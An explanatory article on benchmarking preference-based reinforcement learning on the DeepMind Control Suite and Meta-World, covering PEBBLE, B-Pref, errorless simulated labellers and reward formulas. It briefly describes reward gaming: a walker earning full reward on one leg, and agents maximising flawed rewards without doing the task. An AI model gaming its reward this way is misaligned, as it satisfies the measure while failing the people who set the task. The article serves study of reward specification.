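# Benchmarking preference-based reinforcement learning on the DeepMind Control Suite and Meta-World

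## How an agent learns from comparisons, and why the labels are usually simulated

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a simulated robot, from judgements that one clip of behaviour is better than another. As in other kinds of reinforcement learning, the agent improves by trial and error, but a designer doesn't have to write a numerical reward by hand. Researchers compare these methods mostly on two collections of simulated tasks: the DeepMind Control Suite, where jointed bodies walk and run, and Meta-World, where a robot arm presses buttons and uses a hammer. In most of these experiments, a short program supplies the judgements instead of a person.

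In ordinary reinforcement learning, time runs in steps. At each step the agent receives a *state* (for a walking robot, roughly the positions and speeds of its joints) and chooses an *action* (the forces to apply at them). The environment responds with the next state and a *reward*, which is a single number. The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing actions, usually a neural network. Its *return* is the total reward it collects, often with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less:

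$$\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$$

Training changes the policy to increase the expected return. In principle the reward is the agent's only information about the task, so a bad reward leads to a bad result. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. It is unclear how to express a reward for either task as a function of a robot's sensors, and an agent trained on a rough approximation may maximise the reward without doing the task. This happens on the benchmarks too. Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in the paper that introduced *PEBBLE*, a widely used preference-based algorithm, trained the Control Suite's two-legged walker on its hand-written reward, and the agent earned the maximum score while walking on one leg.

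*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea of learning from comparisons to two 2011 papers, one by Akrour and colleagues and the other by Cheng and colleagues. The survey treats "reinforcement learning from human feedback", the name familiar from language models, as a wider term than "preference-based reinforcement learning" because it also covers feedback such as numerical ratings, corrections and written comments.

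### The training loop

Most current methods follow the loop that Christiano and colleagues set out. It uses two networks, a policy and a *reward model* that predicts the reward for a given state and action.

1. The agent acts with its current policy and stores what happens.
2. The algorithm cuts *segments* out of the stored behaviour, meaning short runs of consecutive states and actions, and pairs them up. Each pair is a *query*.
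3. A labeller answers each query with a *preference label*: first segment better, second better, or a tie.
4. Supervised learning fits the reward model to the labels gathered so far.
5. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy to maximise the predicted reward, and the loop starts again.

In the 2017 experiments, a segment lasted one to two seconds, and people could also click "can't tell", which discarded the query. Queries are limited by the *query budget*, the total number a method may use during training, so much research goes into step 2. Christiano and colleagues trained an ensemble of reward models and asked people about the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most. They called this a crude approximation, and on some tasks it did worse than picking pairs at random.

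In step 5, the reward model keeps changing while the policy learns from it. The 2017 paper used algorithms that learn only from fresh behaviour, which tolerate these changes but need a lot of experience. To reuse old experience, Lee and colleagues' PEBBLE recomputes the predicted reward of every stored step each time the reward model changes. It also lets the agent explore for a while before the first query, because an untrained agent mostly flails, and a labeller has little basis for choosing between two clips of flailing.

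### From a label to a reward

A label concerns a whole segment, while the policy needs a number at every step. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for analysing paired comparisons, connects the two. Write $\hat r(s,a)$ for the predicted reward and $\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2$ for "the labeller prefers the first segment". Then

$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(s^2_t, a^2_t)}$$

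The odds of preferring one segment over another grow exponentially with how much its summed reward exceeds the other's. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

Suppose the reward model predicts rewards that sum to 3 over the first segment and 2 over the second. Since $e^3 \approx 20.1$ and $e^2 \approx 7.4$, the predicted probability that the labeller prefers the first is $20.1 / 27.5$, or about 0.73. This probability depends only on the difference between the sums, so sums of 103 and 102 would give the same result. If the segments are 25 steps long, a difference of 1 is an average of 0.04 per step.

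Fitting the reward model means minimising the cross-entropy loss, averaged over the stored queries:

$$L = -\left[\, y \log P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) + (1-y) \log P(\sigma^2 \succ \sigma^1) \,\right]$$

where $y$ is 1 if the labeller preferred the first segment, 0 if the second, and 0.5 for a tie. In the example, a label that agrees with the prediction costs $-\ln 0.73 \approx 0.31$. A label that disagrees costs $-\ln 0.27 \approx 1.31$. The slope of the loss with respect to the lead is simply $P - y$, so the agreeing label pushes the two sums further apart with a force of 0.27, and the disagreeing one pushes the first sum down and the second up with a force of 0.73. A tie also pulls them together, but only with a force of 0.23.

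A single label doesn't indicate which moment in a segment led to the preference. The network learns this from many queries, as similar states appear in both preferred and rejected segments.

Confident mistakes produce a large loss. If the model predicts that one segment's total reward is 10 higher and the label favours the other segment, that query adds about 10 to the loss. Christiano and colleagues reduced this effect by assuming that a person answers at random 10% of the time. The model then never gives either answer less than a 5% chance, which caps the loss from a contrary label at about 3. They also normalised the reward model's output before the policy used it, because comparisons between segments of equal length don't determine the reward's zero point. Adding a constant to every step's reward changes none of the probabilities.

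### Online and offline

The loop above is *online*, meaning that the agent collects new behaviour and the labeller answers new queries about it throughout training. *Offline* methods learn from a fixed dataset of behaviour and labels. For example, *PrefMoE* (2026) fits its reward models to existing labels, including some for five Meta-World tasks. Kaufmann and colleagues note that a static dataset makes a method much easier to develop and evaluate. Work on online methods has also continued, and the overview in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) describes successors to PEBBLE that aim to use fewer queries or filter out wrong labels.

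There is a reason to keep asking during training. In one experiment Christiano and colleagues gathered all their labels at the start and then let the agent carry on learning. The results were poor, since the reward model had only seen early, clumsy behaviour and captured only part of the true reward. In the video game Pong some of these agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and played rallies that repeated forever. (This is not quite offline learning in the sense above. The agent went on collecting new experience, and only the labels stood still.)

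### The errorless simulated labeller

A *simulated labeller* is a program that answers queries from the *task reward*, the hand-written reward that the suite supplies with each task. The learner never sees that reward directly. The simplest version always prefers the segment with the larger sum. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, a benchmark that draws tasks from both suites, define it in effect as

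$$y = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \sum_t r(s^1_t, a^1_t) > \sum_t r(s^2_t, a^2_t) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $r$ has no hat because it is the task reward itself, not a prediction. Papers call this program an oracle, a scripted teacher or a perfectly rational teacher, all of which mean a simulated labeller that makes no errors. Under this formula, the second segment is preferred in an exact tie. The 2017 version labelled ties as indifference instead, which made a difference in Atari games because two short clips often both have zero reward.

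The errorless labeller is a limiting case of the Bradley-Terry model. Lee and colleagues multiply the sums in that model by a constant $\beta$, which they call rationality. With task-reward sums of 3 and 2, a labeller with $\beta = 1$ picks the first segment 73% of the time, and one with $\beta = 10$ picks it more than 99.99% of the time. This probability approaches 100% as $\beta$ goes to infinity. At $\beta = 0$ the labeller picks either segment with equal probability. B-Pref creates labellers that make mistakes by changing $\beta$ and other settings of the same program.

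The reward model assumes that the labeller's choices are a little random, but these labels contain no randomness. An errorless label records which segment won but not by how much, so a lead of 0.01 and a lead of 10 produce the same label. Even after the reward model orders every stored pair correctly, it can lower the loss further by scaling up its predicted rewards. For example, doubling the predicted sums from 3 and 2 to 6 and 4 raises the probability that the first segment wins from 0.73 to 0.88, without adding any information about the task.

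Researchers use a simulated labeller mostly to save time. The contractors in the 2017 experiments took 3 to 5 seconds per query, and the paper puts 5,000 labels at about $36 of minimum-wage labour, compared with about $25 of computing. That is cheap for training one agent, but comparing methods takes many more labels. On locomotion tasks, the PEBBLE experiments used up to 1,400 queries per run and repeated each run ten times. At 4 seconds a query, a person would need more than 15 hours without a break to label one curve at that budget, for one method on one task. Those labels can't simply be reused for another online method, because its agent behaves differently and so produces different clips. A program answers instantly, costs nothing, and gives the same answer to the same pair every time.

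Simulated labels also make the agent easier to evaluate, because the experimenter knows the reward behind them and can measure how much of it the trained agent collects. Lee and colleagues divide this amount by what an agent trained directly on the task reward collects, which gives the *normalised return*. A value of 1 means that the two agents collected the same amount. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) had already given both reasons for simulating labels, objective evaluation and faster experiments. *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026) computes its labels the same way on a Meta-World reaching task, citing control and reproducibility.

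Simulated labels were in use before deep learning was applied to preference-based reinforcement learning. Christiano and colleagues note that Wilson and colleagues tested a preference method in 2012 on synthetic answers drawn from their own statistical model. But the 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues set the pattern that later work copied. It compared labels from real people with those from a "synthetic oracle" on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games, and the human labels typically did slightly worse. The simulated labels were there as a baseline for the human ones, but when the paper removed parts of the algorithm one at a time to see which mattered, it used only simulated labels. PEBBLE brought the scripted labeller to the Control Suite and Meta-World for its main comparisons and used human feedback only for demonstrations of new behaviours. Simulated labels are still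 normal in 2026. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) simulates all the feedback in its online experiments on six Control Suite tasks, and *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) starts from errorless labels on both suites before corrupting some of them.

The same task reward produces the labels and scores the agent, which is a problem because the method is meant for tasks where nobody has such a reward. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that it is the tasks without a reward function where their approach would be useful in practice, and on those tasks they could judge the agent only by watching it.

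A good score under these conditions means that a method used a few hundred or a few thousand comparisons to recover a function its tester already had. This is a fair test of how efficiently the method uses labels, but a much weaker test of whether the agent does what a person would want. If the task reward gives the one-legged walker's gait full marks, an errorless labeller has no grounds for preferring a two-legged gait, and the final score will not reflect the difference either. The program can also use information that a viewer cannot see. In the 2017 study, the experimenters removed the penalty on large joint forces from the standard robotics rewards because it would not show up in a video. Li and colleagues call access to an oracle "a limiting assumption", and Lee and colleagues call evaluation on the ideal labeller alone unrealistic.

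A high score may not come from the labels. Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021) argue in *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* that standard benchmarks often reveal the goal in other ways. Many Atari games end when an agent plays badly, so agents driven by curiosity alone, which never receive the game's reward, tend to score well. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, an agent that received a constant reward at every step reached about a third of expert performance, because staying upright, which kept the episode going, was most of what it needed to do. Christiano and colleagues had worried about the same problem and replaced early endings with a penalty that the agent had to learn about.

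The competition avoided this circularity by using Minecraft tasks with no reward function, such as building a waterfall and taking a scenic picture of it, and having people watch videos of two agents and pick the better one. This is less convenient, and the organisers concede that nobody can reproduce the scores exactly, since different people may judge the same videos differently.

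## What the DeepMind Control Suite and Meta-World measure

Benchmarks use the task reward to generate the simulated labeller's answers and, on many tasks, to compute the final score. Readers therefore need to know the reward's formula to interpret a result. The Control Suite's formulas are short enough to work through by hand. Meta-World's are longer, and its maintainers once replaced all of them while keeping the task names.

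### Walking and running in the Control Suite

The DeepMind Control Suite, released in 2018, is a set of simulated bodies with one or more tasks for each. The MuJoCo physics engine calculates how the joints move and how the feet push against the ground. *V-Simba* (2026), a study of agents that learn from camera images, reports that the simplest task has a state of 3 numbers and an action of 1, while the most complex has a state of 223 and an action of 38. The study leaves out the suite's easy tasks because they are uninformative.

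For B-Pref, Lee and colleagues took two walking tasks from the suite, Walker-walk and Quadruped-walk. *Residual Reward Models* (Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues, 2025) uses the same two to test a method that adds a learned correction to a rough first-guess reward, and gives the hidden task rewards in full. The walker has two legs and moves in a vertical plane, so it can fall forwards or backwards but not sideways. Its observation has 24 numbers (14 for the orientations of its body parts, 1 for the height of its torso and 9 for velocities) and its action has 6. The quadruped moves in three dimensions, and its observation has 78 numbers and its action 12.

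An episode lasts 1,000 steps in both tasks. For the walker, that is 25 seconds of simulated time, so a 50-step segment lasts 1.25 seconds. Unlike on Hopper, a fall doesn't end the episode, so an agent gains nothing just from prolonging it.

The walker has three tasks: stand, walk and run. Their rewards share the same parts. Let $h$ be the height of the torso in metres, $z$ the cosine of its tilt (1 when upright, 0 when horizontal, −1 when upside down) and $v$ the forward speed in metres per second. Then

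$$H = \begin{cases} 1 & h \ge 1.2 \\ 0.1^{\left((1.2-h)/0.6\right)^2} & h < 1.2 \end{cases} \qquad U = \frac{1+z}{2} \qquad M = \min\left(\max\left(\frac{v}{v^*},\,0\right),\,1\right)$$

where $v^*$ is the target speed, 1 for walking and 8 for running. The reward for standing is

$$r_{\text{stand}} = \frac{3H + U}{4}$$

and the reward for walking or running is

$$r_{\text{move}} = r_{\text{stand}} \cdot \frac{5M + 1}{6}$$

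Suppose the walker is in a crouch, with its torso 0.9 metres up and leaning at about 37 degrees ($z = 0.8$), and is creeping forward at 0.5 metres per second. The height term is $0.1^{0.25} \approx 0.56$ and the upright term is 0.9, so the standing reward is $(1.69 + 0.9)/4 \approx 0.65$. For walking, $M = 0.5$ and the multiplier is $3.5/6 \approx 0.58$, which gives 0.38. For running, $M$ is only 0.0625, and the reward comes to 0.14. Here are the same calculations for a few other cases:

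| What the walker does in one step | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upright, not moving | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Upright, moving at 1 m/s | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.27 |
| Crouched and leaning, 0.5 m/s | 0.65 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| Lying flat (torso at 0.3 m), sliding at 1 m/s | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.03 |

The reward at each step lies between 0 and 1, and an agent can collect at most 1,000 in an episode. Even a walker that only learns to stand still collects about 167 on the walking task. Cao and colleagues say a fallen walker earns nothing however fast it slides, but by their formula it earns 0.13 per step, not far below the 0.17 for standing still.

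The quadruped's reward is simpler, the product of an upright term and a speed term:

$$r = \frac{1+z}{2} \cdot \min(\max(v + 0.5,\,0),\,1)$$

At $v = 0$ the speed term is 0.5, so a quadruped that stands upright and never takes a step collects 500 out of 1,000. An agent could therefore get a normalised return of 0.5 on Quadruped-walk without learning to walk, whereas the same score on Walker-walk requires some forward motion.

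These formulas use only the torso's height, its tilt and the body's speed, which is why the walker in the PEBBLE experiments could earn full reward on one leg. Speed above the target is not penalized. Once two agents both walk well, their rewards differ almost entirely because of torso tilt. For example, suppose the walker is tall enough and fast enough throughout two 50-step segments, but leans 5 degrees in the first and 10 degrees in the second. The summed rewards are 49.98 and 49.91, so an errorless labeller always prefers the first.

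Tasks with the same name can have different rewards. *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (2025), another study of reward learning, rebuilt Walker-walk in a different version of the simulator with a slightly different reward formula, also called the ground truth. This formula multiplies the posture term by $M$ instead of $(5M+1)/6$, so standing still earns zero. The change can reverse a label. For example, the labeller might compare 50 steps of standing still with 50 steps of sliding along the floor at 1 metre per second, as in the last row of the table. Under the suite's reward, standing sums to 8.3 and sliding to 6.5, so the labeller prefers standing. Under the rebuilt reward, the sums are 0 and at least 6.25, so it prefers sliding.

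### Fifty tasks for one robot arm

*Meta-World* (Yu, Quillen and colleagues, 2019) has 50 tasks for one simulated Sawyer robot arm at a table. They include opening drawers and windows, hammering a screw, pushing a mug under a coffee machine and dunking a basketball. Like the Control Suite, Meta-World uses MuJoCo to simulate physics.

All 50 tasks use the same format for actions and observations. An action is 4 numbers between −1 and 1: three for how far to move the hand in each direction and one for how hard to close the gripper. *Meta-World+* (McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues, 2025), an audit and re-release of the benchmark, describes the 39 numbers in an observation. The first 18 cover the current step: 3 for the hand's position, 1 for the opening of the gripper, and 7 for the position and orientation of each of up to two objects, with zeros if there is no second object. The next 18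 are the same numbers from the previous step, and the last 3 are the coordinates of the goal.

Yu and colleagues gave the tasks a shared format so they could study agents that learn many tasks. In the multi-task tests, MT10 and MT50, one policy has to learn 10 or all 50 tasks together. In the meta-learning tests, ML10 and ML45, an agent trains on 10 or 45 tasks and then has to learn five new ones from a little experience. The best multi-task method in the original paper succeeded only 68% of the time on MT10 and 38.5% on MT50. Researchers still use the suite this way, for example in *METTA* (2026).

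Preference studies normally train a fresh agent on one task at a time. Yu and colleagues did this too, but only to check that each task was solvable, and they state that it is not an official way to use Meta-World. A standard algorithm, soft actor-critic, learned all 50 tasks to some degree when trained on the task reward. Lee and colleagues picked two tasks for B-Pref, Button Press and Sweep Into (sweeping a puck into a hole), and Cao and colleagues added opening and unlocking a door. These single-task experiments are among the easier uses of Meta-World, but they help explain failures. If soft actor-critic can solve a task from the task reward and a preference method built on it can't, the problem is probably in the labels or the reward model.

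Several settings vary from paper to paper, and they affect the results:

- **Goal positions.** Cao and colleagues change the positions of objects and goals between episodes, where a simpler version keeps them fixed. A policy for a fixed button can memorise one movement.
- **Whether the agent sees the goal.** METTA masks the goal coordinates when the agent trains on variations of one task, so that it has to find the goal by trial and error. For preference learning, a hidden goal that moves would also cause trouble for the reward model, because the same observation could be good in one episode and bad in the next.
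- **Episode length.** Meta-World comes with a scripted controller for each task. *Efficient Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with Cross-Task Policy Guidance* (2025) ran these controllers for 100 episodes per task. With 150 steps per episode, they passed 90% success on only 42 of the 50 tasks, and on Disassemble they managed 50%. With 200 steps they passed 90% on all 50. Yu and colleagues and Cao and colleagues both allow 500.

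### The two versions of the Meta-World rewards

Each Meta-World task has a dense reward, which gives some credit at every step for getting closer to the goal, while a sparse reward gives credit only on completion. Meta-World has had two sets of dense rewards, now called V1 and V2.

V1 began as a single reward for a pick-and-place task with a wall in the way. It guided the arm through a fixed sequence: move above the object with the gripper open, go down, close the gripper, lift high enough to clear any walls, move above the goal, and go down again. For other tasks, the designers deleted the steps that didn't apply. The rewards could get very large; on the pick-and-place task, the reward starts slightly below zero and reaches about 1,200 per step. McLean and colleagues add that on some tasks, an agent could optimise its V1 reward without ever reaching a high success rate.

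V1 also stores whether the gripper has already closed around the object, so its reward can depend on earlier events. This is a problem for preference learning because the reward model in the standard loop takes only the current state and action as input. If the stored information can't be recovered from them, the model can't reproduce the reward exactly, however many labels it is trained on.

At some point the maintainers overwrote V1 with V2, a set of 50 mostly separate reward formulas. The designers wanted rewards that depend only on the current state, have similar scales across tasks, and don't force a particular route to the goal. They also wanted PPO, another standard algorithm, to solve each task within 20 million steps. PPO reaches roughly 90% success on at least 45 of the tasks.

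V2 treats a task as a list of conditions, such as "the hand is at the handle" and "the window is open", and scores each one between 0 and 1 according to how nearly it holds. (This is known as fuzzy logic.) To require two conditions at once, it combines their scores $a$ and $b$ with the Hamacher product:

$$T(a,b) = \frac{ab}{a + b - ab}$$

If one condition holds completely, the result is the other condition's score ($T(1, b) = b$). If both are half satisfied, the result is 1/3. The designers combine alternatives in a weighted sum, then multiply by 10, so the reward runs from about 0 to 10, with 10 for a solved task.

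McLean and colleagues found that researchers had been comparing results across the two versions, often without realising it. They reran several multi-task methods on both, with ten seeds each. The table gives MT10 success rates for three of these methods, Soft Modularization, PaCo and MOORE, next to the figures from the comparison table in the MOORE paper. All three are network designs for sharing what an agent learns across tasks.

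| Method | Earlier published figure | Rerun on V1 | Rerun on V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft Modularization | 71.8% (V1) | 71.4% | 84.9% |
| PaCo | 85.4% (V2) | 26.2% | 73.6% |
| MOORE | 88.7% (V2) | 61.4% | 83.2% |

MOORE's published 17-point lead over Soft Modularization came from a change of reward, since the MOORE result used the V2 reward and the Soft Modularization result used V1. When both methods use the same reward, Soft Modularization is ahead by 10 points on V1 and by 1.7 points on V2, though the V2 gap is too small to show that it is better. PaCo's success rate also nearly triples between the two versions with no change to the method.

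The audit gives PaCo's published MT10 score as 85.4% in one place and 71.6% in another, and its own V2 result for MOORE on MT50 as both 65.3% and 72.0%. McLean and colleagues also couldn't reproduce the 90% on MT10 reported for a method called PCGrad, and got 70.5%. They think the original experiments probably used an early version of Meta-World that no longer exists. None of this makes the mixed comparison valid, since the V1 and V2 columns come from the same code.

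The audit's experiments train on many tasks together and use the task reward directly, so the sizes of these gaps don't carry over to preference studies. Part of V1's problem is that its rewards have very different scales on different tasks, but an agent trained on one task has to handle only one of those scales. A preference-trained agent receives the reward model's output, which has its own scale, instead of the 1,200. In Cao and colleagues' method, for example, the part of the reward that comes from the labels stays between −1 and 1, and the agent maximises the sum of that part and the first-guess reward.

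In preference learning, changing the reward changes the labels as well as the score. An errorless labeller picks whichever segment has the larger summed reward, so multiplying every reward by 120 would not change its answers, although it would make a labeller with random errors more accurate. But the V1 and V2 rewards also differ in shape. An arm that takes a low, direct route to the goal may do well under V2 and lose credit under V1 for not lifting the object first. Two preference methods that ran on different versions therefore learned from different labellers, and on a task where the V1 reward doesn't lead to success, even a perfect preference method would learn the wrong behaviour.

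The new release keeps both versions and makes the user choose one. McLean and colleagues also urge researchers to run their own baselines instead of copying numbers from older papers. *Benchmarking Massively Parallelized Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Robotics Tasks* (2025) created a third set of rewards for the same 50 tasks when it moved them to another simulator, replaced the Sawyer with a Franka Panda arm and retuned each task's reward.

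### Return and success

Yu and colleagues point out that the reward value doesn't directly show whether the arm has completed its task. They therefore gave each task a separate success condition, usually that the object is within a small distance of its goal, such as 5 centimetres. The Control Suite's walking tasks have no such condition, and studies report return on them. On Meta-World, both Lee and colleagues and Cao and colleagues report the success rate.

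On Meta-World, the preference labels come from the dense reward and the score comes from the success condition, which makes the evaluation slightly less circular than using the dense reward for both. The two can disagree, but the success condition is hardly an independent check, because the same designers wrote both programs for the same objects.

The reward for opening a window shows how. In the form that Cao and colleagues print, it is $10 \cdot T(W, G)$. $W$ measures how close the window handle is to its open position, and is 1 within 5 centimetres. $G$ measures how close the hand is to the handle, and is 1 within 2 centimetres. Outside those bands, each falls off as

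$$\frac{1}{1 + 9a^2}$$

where $a$ is the distance beyond the band, divided by a margin that depends on where things were at the start of the episode.

Suppose that the handle has to travel 20 centimetres and the hand starts 30 centimetres away from it. (These distances and the two segments below are made up, but the formula is the real one.)

In segment A, the arm has pulled the window halfway and stalled, with its hand on the handle. The handle is 10 centimetres from its goal, so $a = 0.05/0.20 = 0.25$ and $W = 0.64$. With $G = 1$, the reward is 6.4 per step, or 160 over 25 steps.

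In segment B, the arm starts from its initial position, reaches the handle, pulls the window all the way and holds it there. The approach takes 15 steps at a reward of about 1 per step, the pull takes 5 steps at an average of about 6, and the last 5 steps earn the full 10 each. The total is about $15 + 30 + 50 = 95$.

The errorless labeller prefers segment A by a wide margin. A person asked which clip shows a better attempt at opening a window would surely pick B, where the window ends up open. The summed reward measures how good the situation was throughout the clip, and A began in a better situation. Progress raises the sum only after it has been made, so a short segment may end before the progress adds much.

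This formula also penalises letting go. If the arm opens the window fully and then moves its hand back to where it began, the task is done, but $G = 0.1$ and the reward falls to 1 per step. The labeller therefore ranks a half-open window with the hand on it above an open window with the hand out of the way.

The reward model can still learn the right behaviour from labels like these. An open window with the hand on the handle earns 10, more than any other state, and if the reward model learns this from many queries, an agent that maximises its predictions will open the window. Over a whole episode, the two arms above are also ranked correctly, because the arm that finishes keeps earning 10 per step while the other stays at 6.4. But an individual label on a short segment doesn't reliably show success.

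Even over whole episodes, return can mislead if the arms differ in speed. An arm that stalled halfway from the first step would collect 3,200 in 500 steps and never succeed. One that earned about 1 per step for 400 steps and then opened the window would succeed but collect only about 1,400. Success rate ranks these two correctly but loses some detail. It counts a handle 6 centimetres from the goal the same as one that never moved, and once two methods both reach 100%, it can separate them only by how quickly they reached it.

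### Images, sparse rewards and goals without a formula

In most of these experiments the reward model has favourable conditions, because its inputs include nearly everything that the hidden reward uses. For instance, the upright term in the quadruped's reward depends on a number that appears in the observation. Meta-World's observations include the positions of the hand, the object and usually the goal, though not the starting positions that set the margins. The reward model therefore has to learn a function of a few dozen well-chosen numbers from the comparisons.

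A real robot mostly has cameras, and Yu and colleagues note that it often has no direct access to the positions of objects. The suites can produce images, but Lee and colleagues used only coordinates in B-Pref because learning from pixels also requires extracting useful features, which would make it harder to compare preference methods. That is a sensible way to isolate one part of the system, but a method's ranking on coordinates may not hold on images. Cao and colleagues tested two Meta-World tasks from 64-by-64-pixel images, and the order of their own variants changed. The variant that got its initial reward estimate from demonstrations was slightly worse than the others on the coordinate-based arm tasks but the best of them on images, probably because it could reuse an image encoder it had already trained.

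Lee and colleagues left out sparse rewards for a similar reason, since these make exploration harder. Meta-World's success conditions could serve as sparse rewards with no extra work. But early in training, the rewards in almost every segment would then sum to zero, and B-Pref's errorless labeller would prefer the second segment whenever both sums were zero. The dense reward lets the labeller compare segments of clumsy behaviour, but someone first had to design one for each of the 50 tasks.

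Neither suite can include a task whose goal cannot be written as a formula. For example, the Control Suite has no task for walking naturally, only for moving forward at a certain speed with the torso upright. Nearly all of Meta-World's tasks require moving an object to a position, and closing a drawer counts as a success whether the arm slams it or shuts it gently.

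## Online experiments with an errorless simulated labeller

Most online experiments with an errorless labeller start from PEBBLE. Most later methods change only one part of it, and several run on the code released with B-Pref.

### One PEBBLE run

Take the two-legged walker learning to walk with a budget of 1,000 queries, under B-Pref's settings. For the first 10,000 steps, or ten episodes, the agent receives no labels. It maximises an artificial reward for novelty instead:

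$$r^{\text{int}}(s_t) = \log \lVert s_t - s_t^{(k)} \rVert$$

Here $s_t^{(k)}$ is the state in the agent's memory that is $k$-th closest to the current one. A state unlike any in memory gets a high reward, so the agent learns to move in varied ways before the labeller judges its behaviour.

The reward model is an ensemble of three networks, each with three layers of 256 units. A final tanh keeps each network's prediction for any step between −1 and 1. A 50-step segment therefore can't sum to more than 50, which limits how far the model can inflate its rewards to lower the loss. The algorithm then starts the first feedback session by drawing a large batch of random pairs of 50-step segments. Each network predicts the probability that the labeller will prefer the first segment in a pair, and the algorithm sends the labeller the 100 pairs with the largest variance between the three predictions.

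Suppose the networks give probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 for pair A, and all give 0.5 for pair B. The variances are about 0.11 and 0, so disagreement sampling ranks pair A higher. The original PEBBLE experiments mostly used entropy sampling, which selects the pairs closest to 0.5 based on a single prediction. Entropy sampling would rank pair B at least as high as pair A.

The labeller compares summed task rewards, the three networks train on its answers, and then policy learning begins. PEBBLE uses soft actor-critic, which trains a critic network to estimate how much reward will follow an action, and shifts the policy towards actions with high estimates while keeping its behaviour somewhat random. Soft actor-critic trained directly on the task reward is also the usual reference for comparison. Because the algorithm reuses old experience, PEBBLE relabels all of it after every session. Lee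 and colleagues tested the parts separately on Quadruped-walk with 1,400 queries. Relabelling helped a lot, and the exploration phase added a further gain. Labels on longer segments were also more useful than labels on single steps.

A session takes place every 20,000 steps, so ten sessions use up the budget by about step 200,000. After that, the reward model stays fixed and the agent continues to train on its rewards.

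The usual baseline is PrefPPO, a reimplementation of the 2017 method by Christiano and colleagues. PEBBLE uses soft actor-critic, but PrefPPO uses PPO, which learns only from data collected by the current policy. In the PEBBLE paper's locomotion experiments, PEBBLE with 1,400 queries matched soft actor-critic trained on the task reward, but PrefPPO with up to 2,100 queries didn't match PPO trained on the task reward. Comparing each method with its own algorithm trained on the task reward is useful because PEBBLE could otherwise outperform PrefPPO just by using a better reinforcement learning algorithm.

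### The B-Pref protocol

Lee and colleagues turned this kind of experiment into B-Pref, a benchmark with four tasks. On Walker-walk and Quadruped-walk, segments last 50 steps and the labeller answers at most 500, 1,000 or 2,000 queries. On Button Press and Sweep Into, segments last 25 steps and the limit is 10,000 or 20,000 queries. Each condition is run ten times, and the main score is the interquartile mean, which is the average of the middle half of the runs. B-Pref also includes five imperfect labellers and uses the errorless one as the reference.

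The arm tasks need many more queries. *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* suggests one reason is that some of these tasks have stages, and a labeller can't give feedback on where the arm should move a block until the arm has learned to pick it up.

A program can easily answer 20,000 queries. A person taking 4 seconds per answer, the middle of the range for the contractors in the 2017 study, would need about 22 hours for one run and 222 hours for ten. People may need longer than 4 seconds. In the PEBBLE paper's demonstrations with human feedback, training took up to 200 queries and at most an hour of a person's time. If 200 queries took the whole hour, each took 18 seconds, and 20,000 at that pace would take 100 hours. The smallest Control Suite budget, 500 queries, would take about 33 minutes at 4 seconds each.

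These budgets are also large relative to the agent's total experience. On the arm tasks, sessions occur every 5,000 steps, so the largest budget, 200 sessions of 100 queries, lasts about a million steps. Each query contains two 25-step clips, so the clips add up to $20{,}000 \times 2 \times 25$, or a million steps. Their total length therefore roughly equals all the agent's experience up to that point, although some moments will appear more than once and others never. The same is true of the walker at 2,000 queries. By contrast, the PEBBLE paper puts the share of experience that needed feedback in the 2017 study at under 1%.

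On the Control Suite tasks, B-Pref scores agents by normalised return, which is the agent's return divided by the return of an agent trained on the task reward. In a hypothetical example, if soft actor-critic trained on the task reward averages 950 on Walker-walk and a preference-trained agent averages 760, the normalised return is 0.80. An agent that fails the task can still score well above zero, as a quadruped that stands still does.

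The normalized score also depends on the reference return used as the denominator. An agent with a return of 600 scores 0.63 against a reference of 950, but 0.86 against a weaker reference of 700. A method built on a weak algorithm can therefore score well if that same algorithm supplies the reference. B-Pref avoids this problem on Button Press and Sweep Into by reporting the success rate instead.

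### What B-Pref's design tests found

PEBBLE beat PrefPPO on most of the tasks, with the largest gaps on the arm tasks. Lee and colleagues gave both methods the exploration phase and disagreement sampling, so the main remaining difference was the reinforcement learning algorithm. PEBBLE uses soft actor-critic, which reuses old experience, while PrefPPO uses PPO, which doesn't. The result is a good reason to build on soft actor-critic, but it is little evidence of which method learns a better reward from the same labels.

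A second test kept PEBBLE fixed and changed how it picks queries, on Quadruped-walk with 1,000 and 2,000 queries. The options were:

- uniform sampling, which picks pairs at random;
- disagreement and entropy sampling, which both look for pairs the reward model is uncertain about;
- coverage sampling, which picks pairs that are spread out, so that no candidate pair is far from one in the selection;
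- two hybrids that filter by uncertainty and then by coverage.

Disagreement and entropy did best. Coverage was no better than random and took longer to compute. This agrees with the original PEBBLE experiments on the quadruped, but the choice of rule mattered much less on the easier tasks in those experiments. The uncertainty rules brought no extra gain on Walker-walk or Cheetah-run (a two-legged runner from the same suite), and little on closing a drawer or opening a window. They generally helped on the harder arm tasks. Christiano and colleagues had already found tasks where their version of disagreement sampling did worse than random selection, so choosing queries by the model's uncertainty is only a reasonable default.

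Keeping the total number of queries the same, Lee and colleagues compared a constant number per session with a schedule that starts at double that number and declines, and one that starts at half and grows. Neither varying schedule gave a big gain over the constant one on most tasks.

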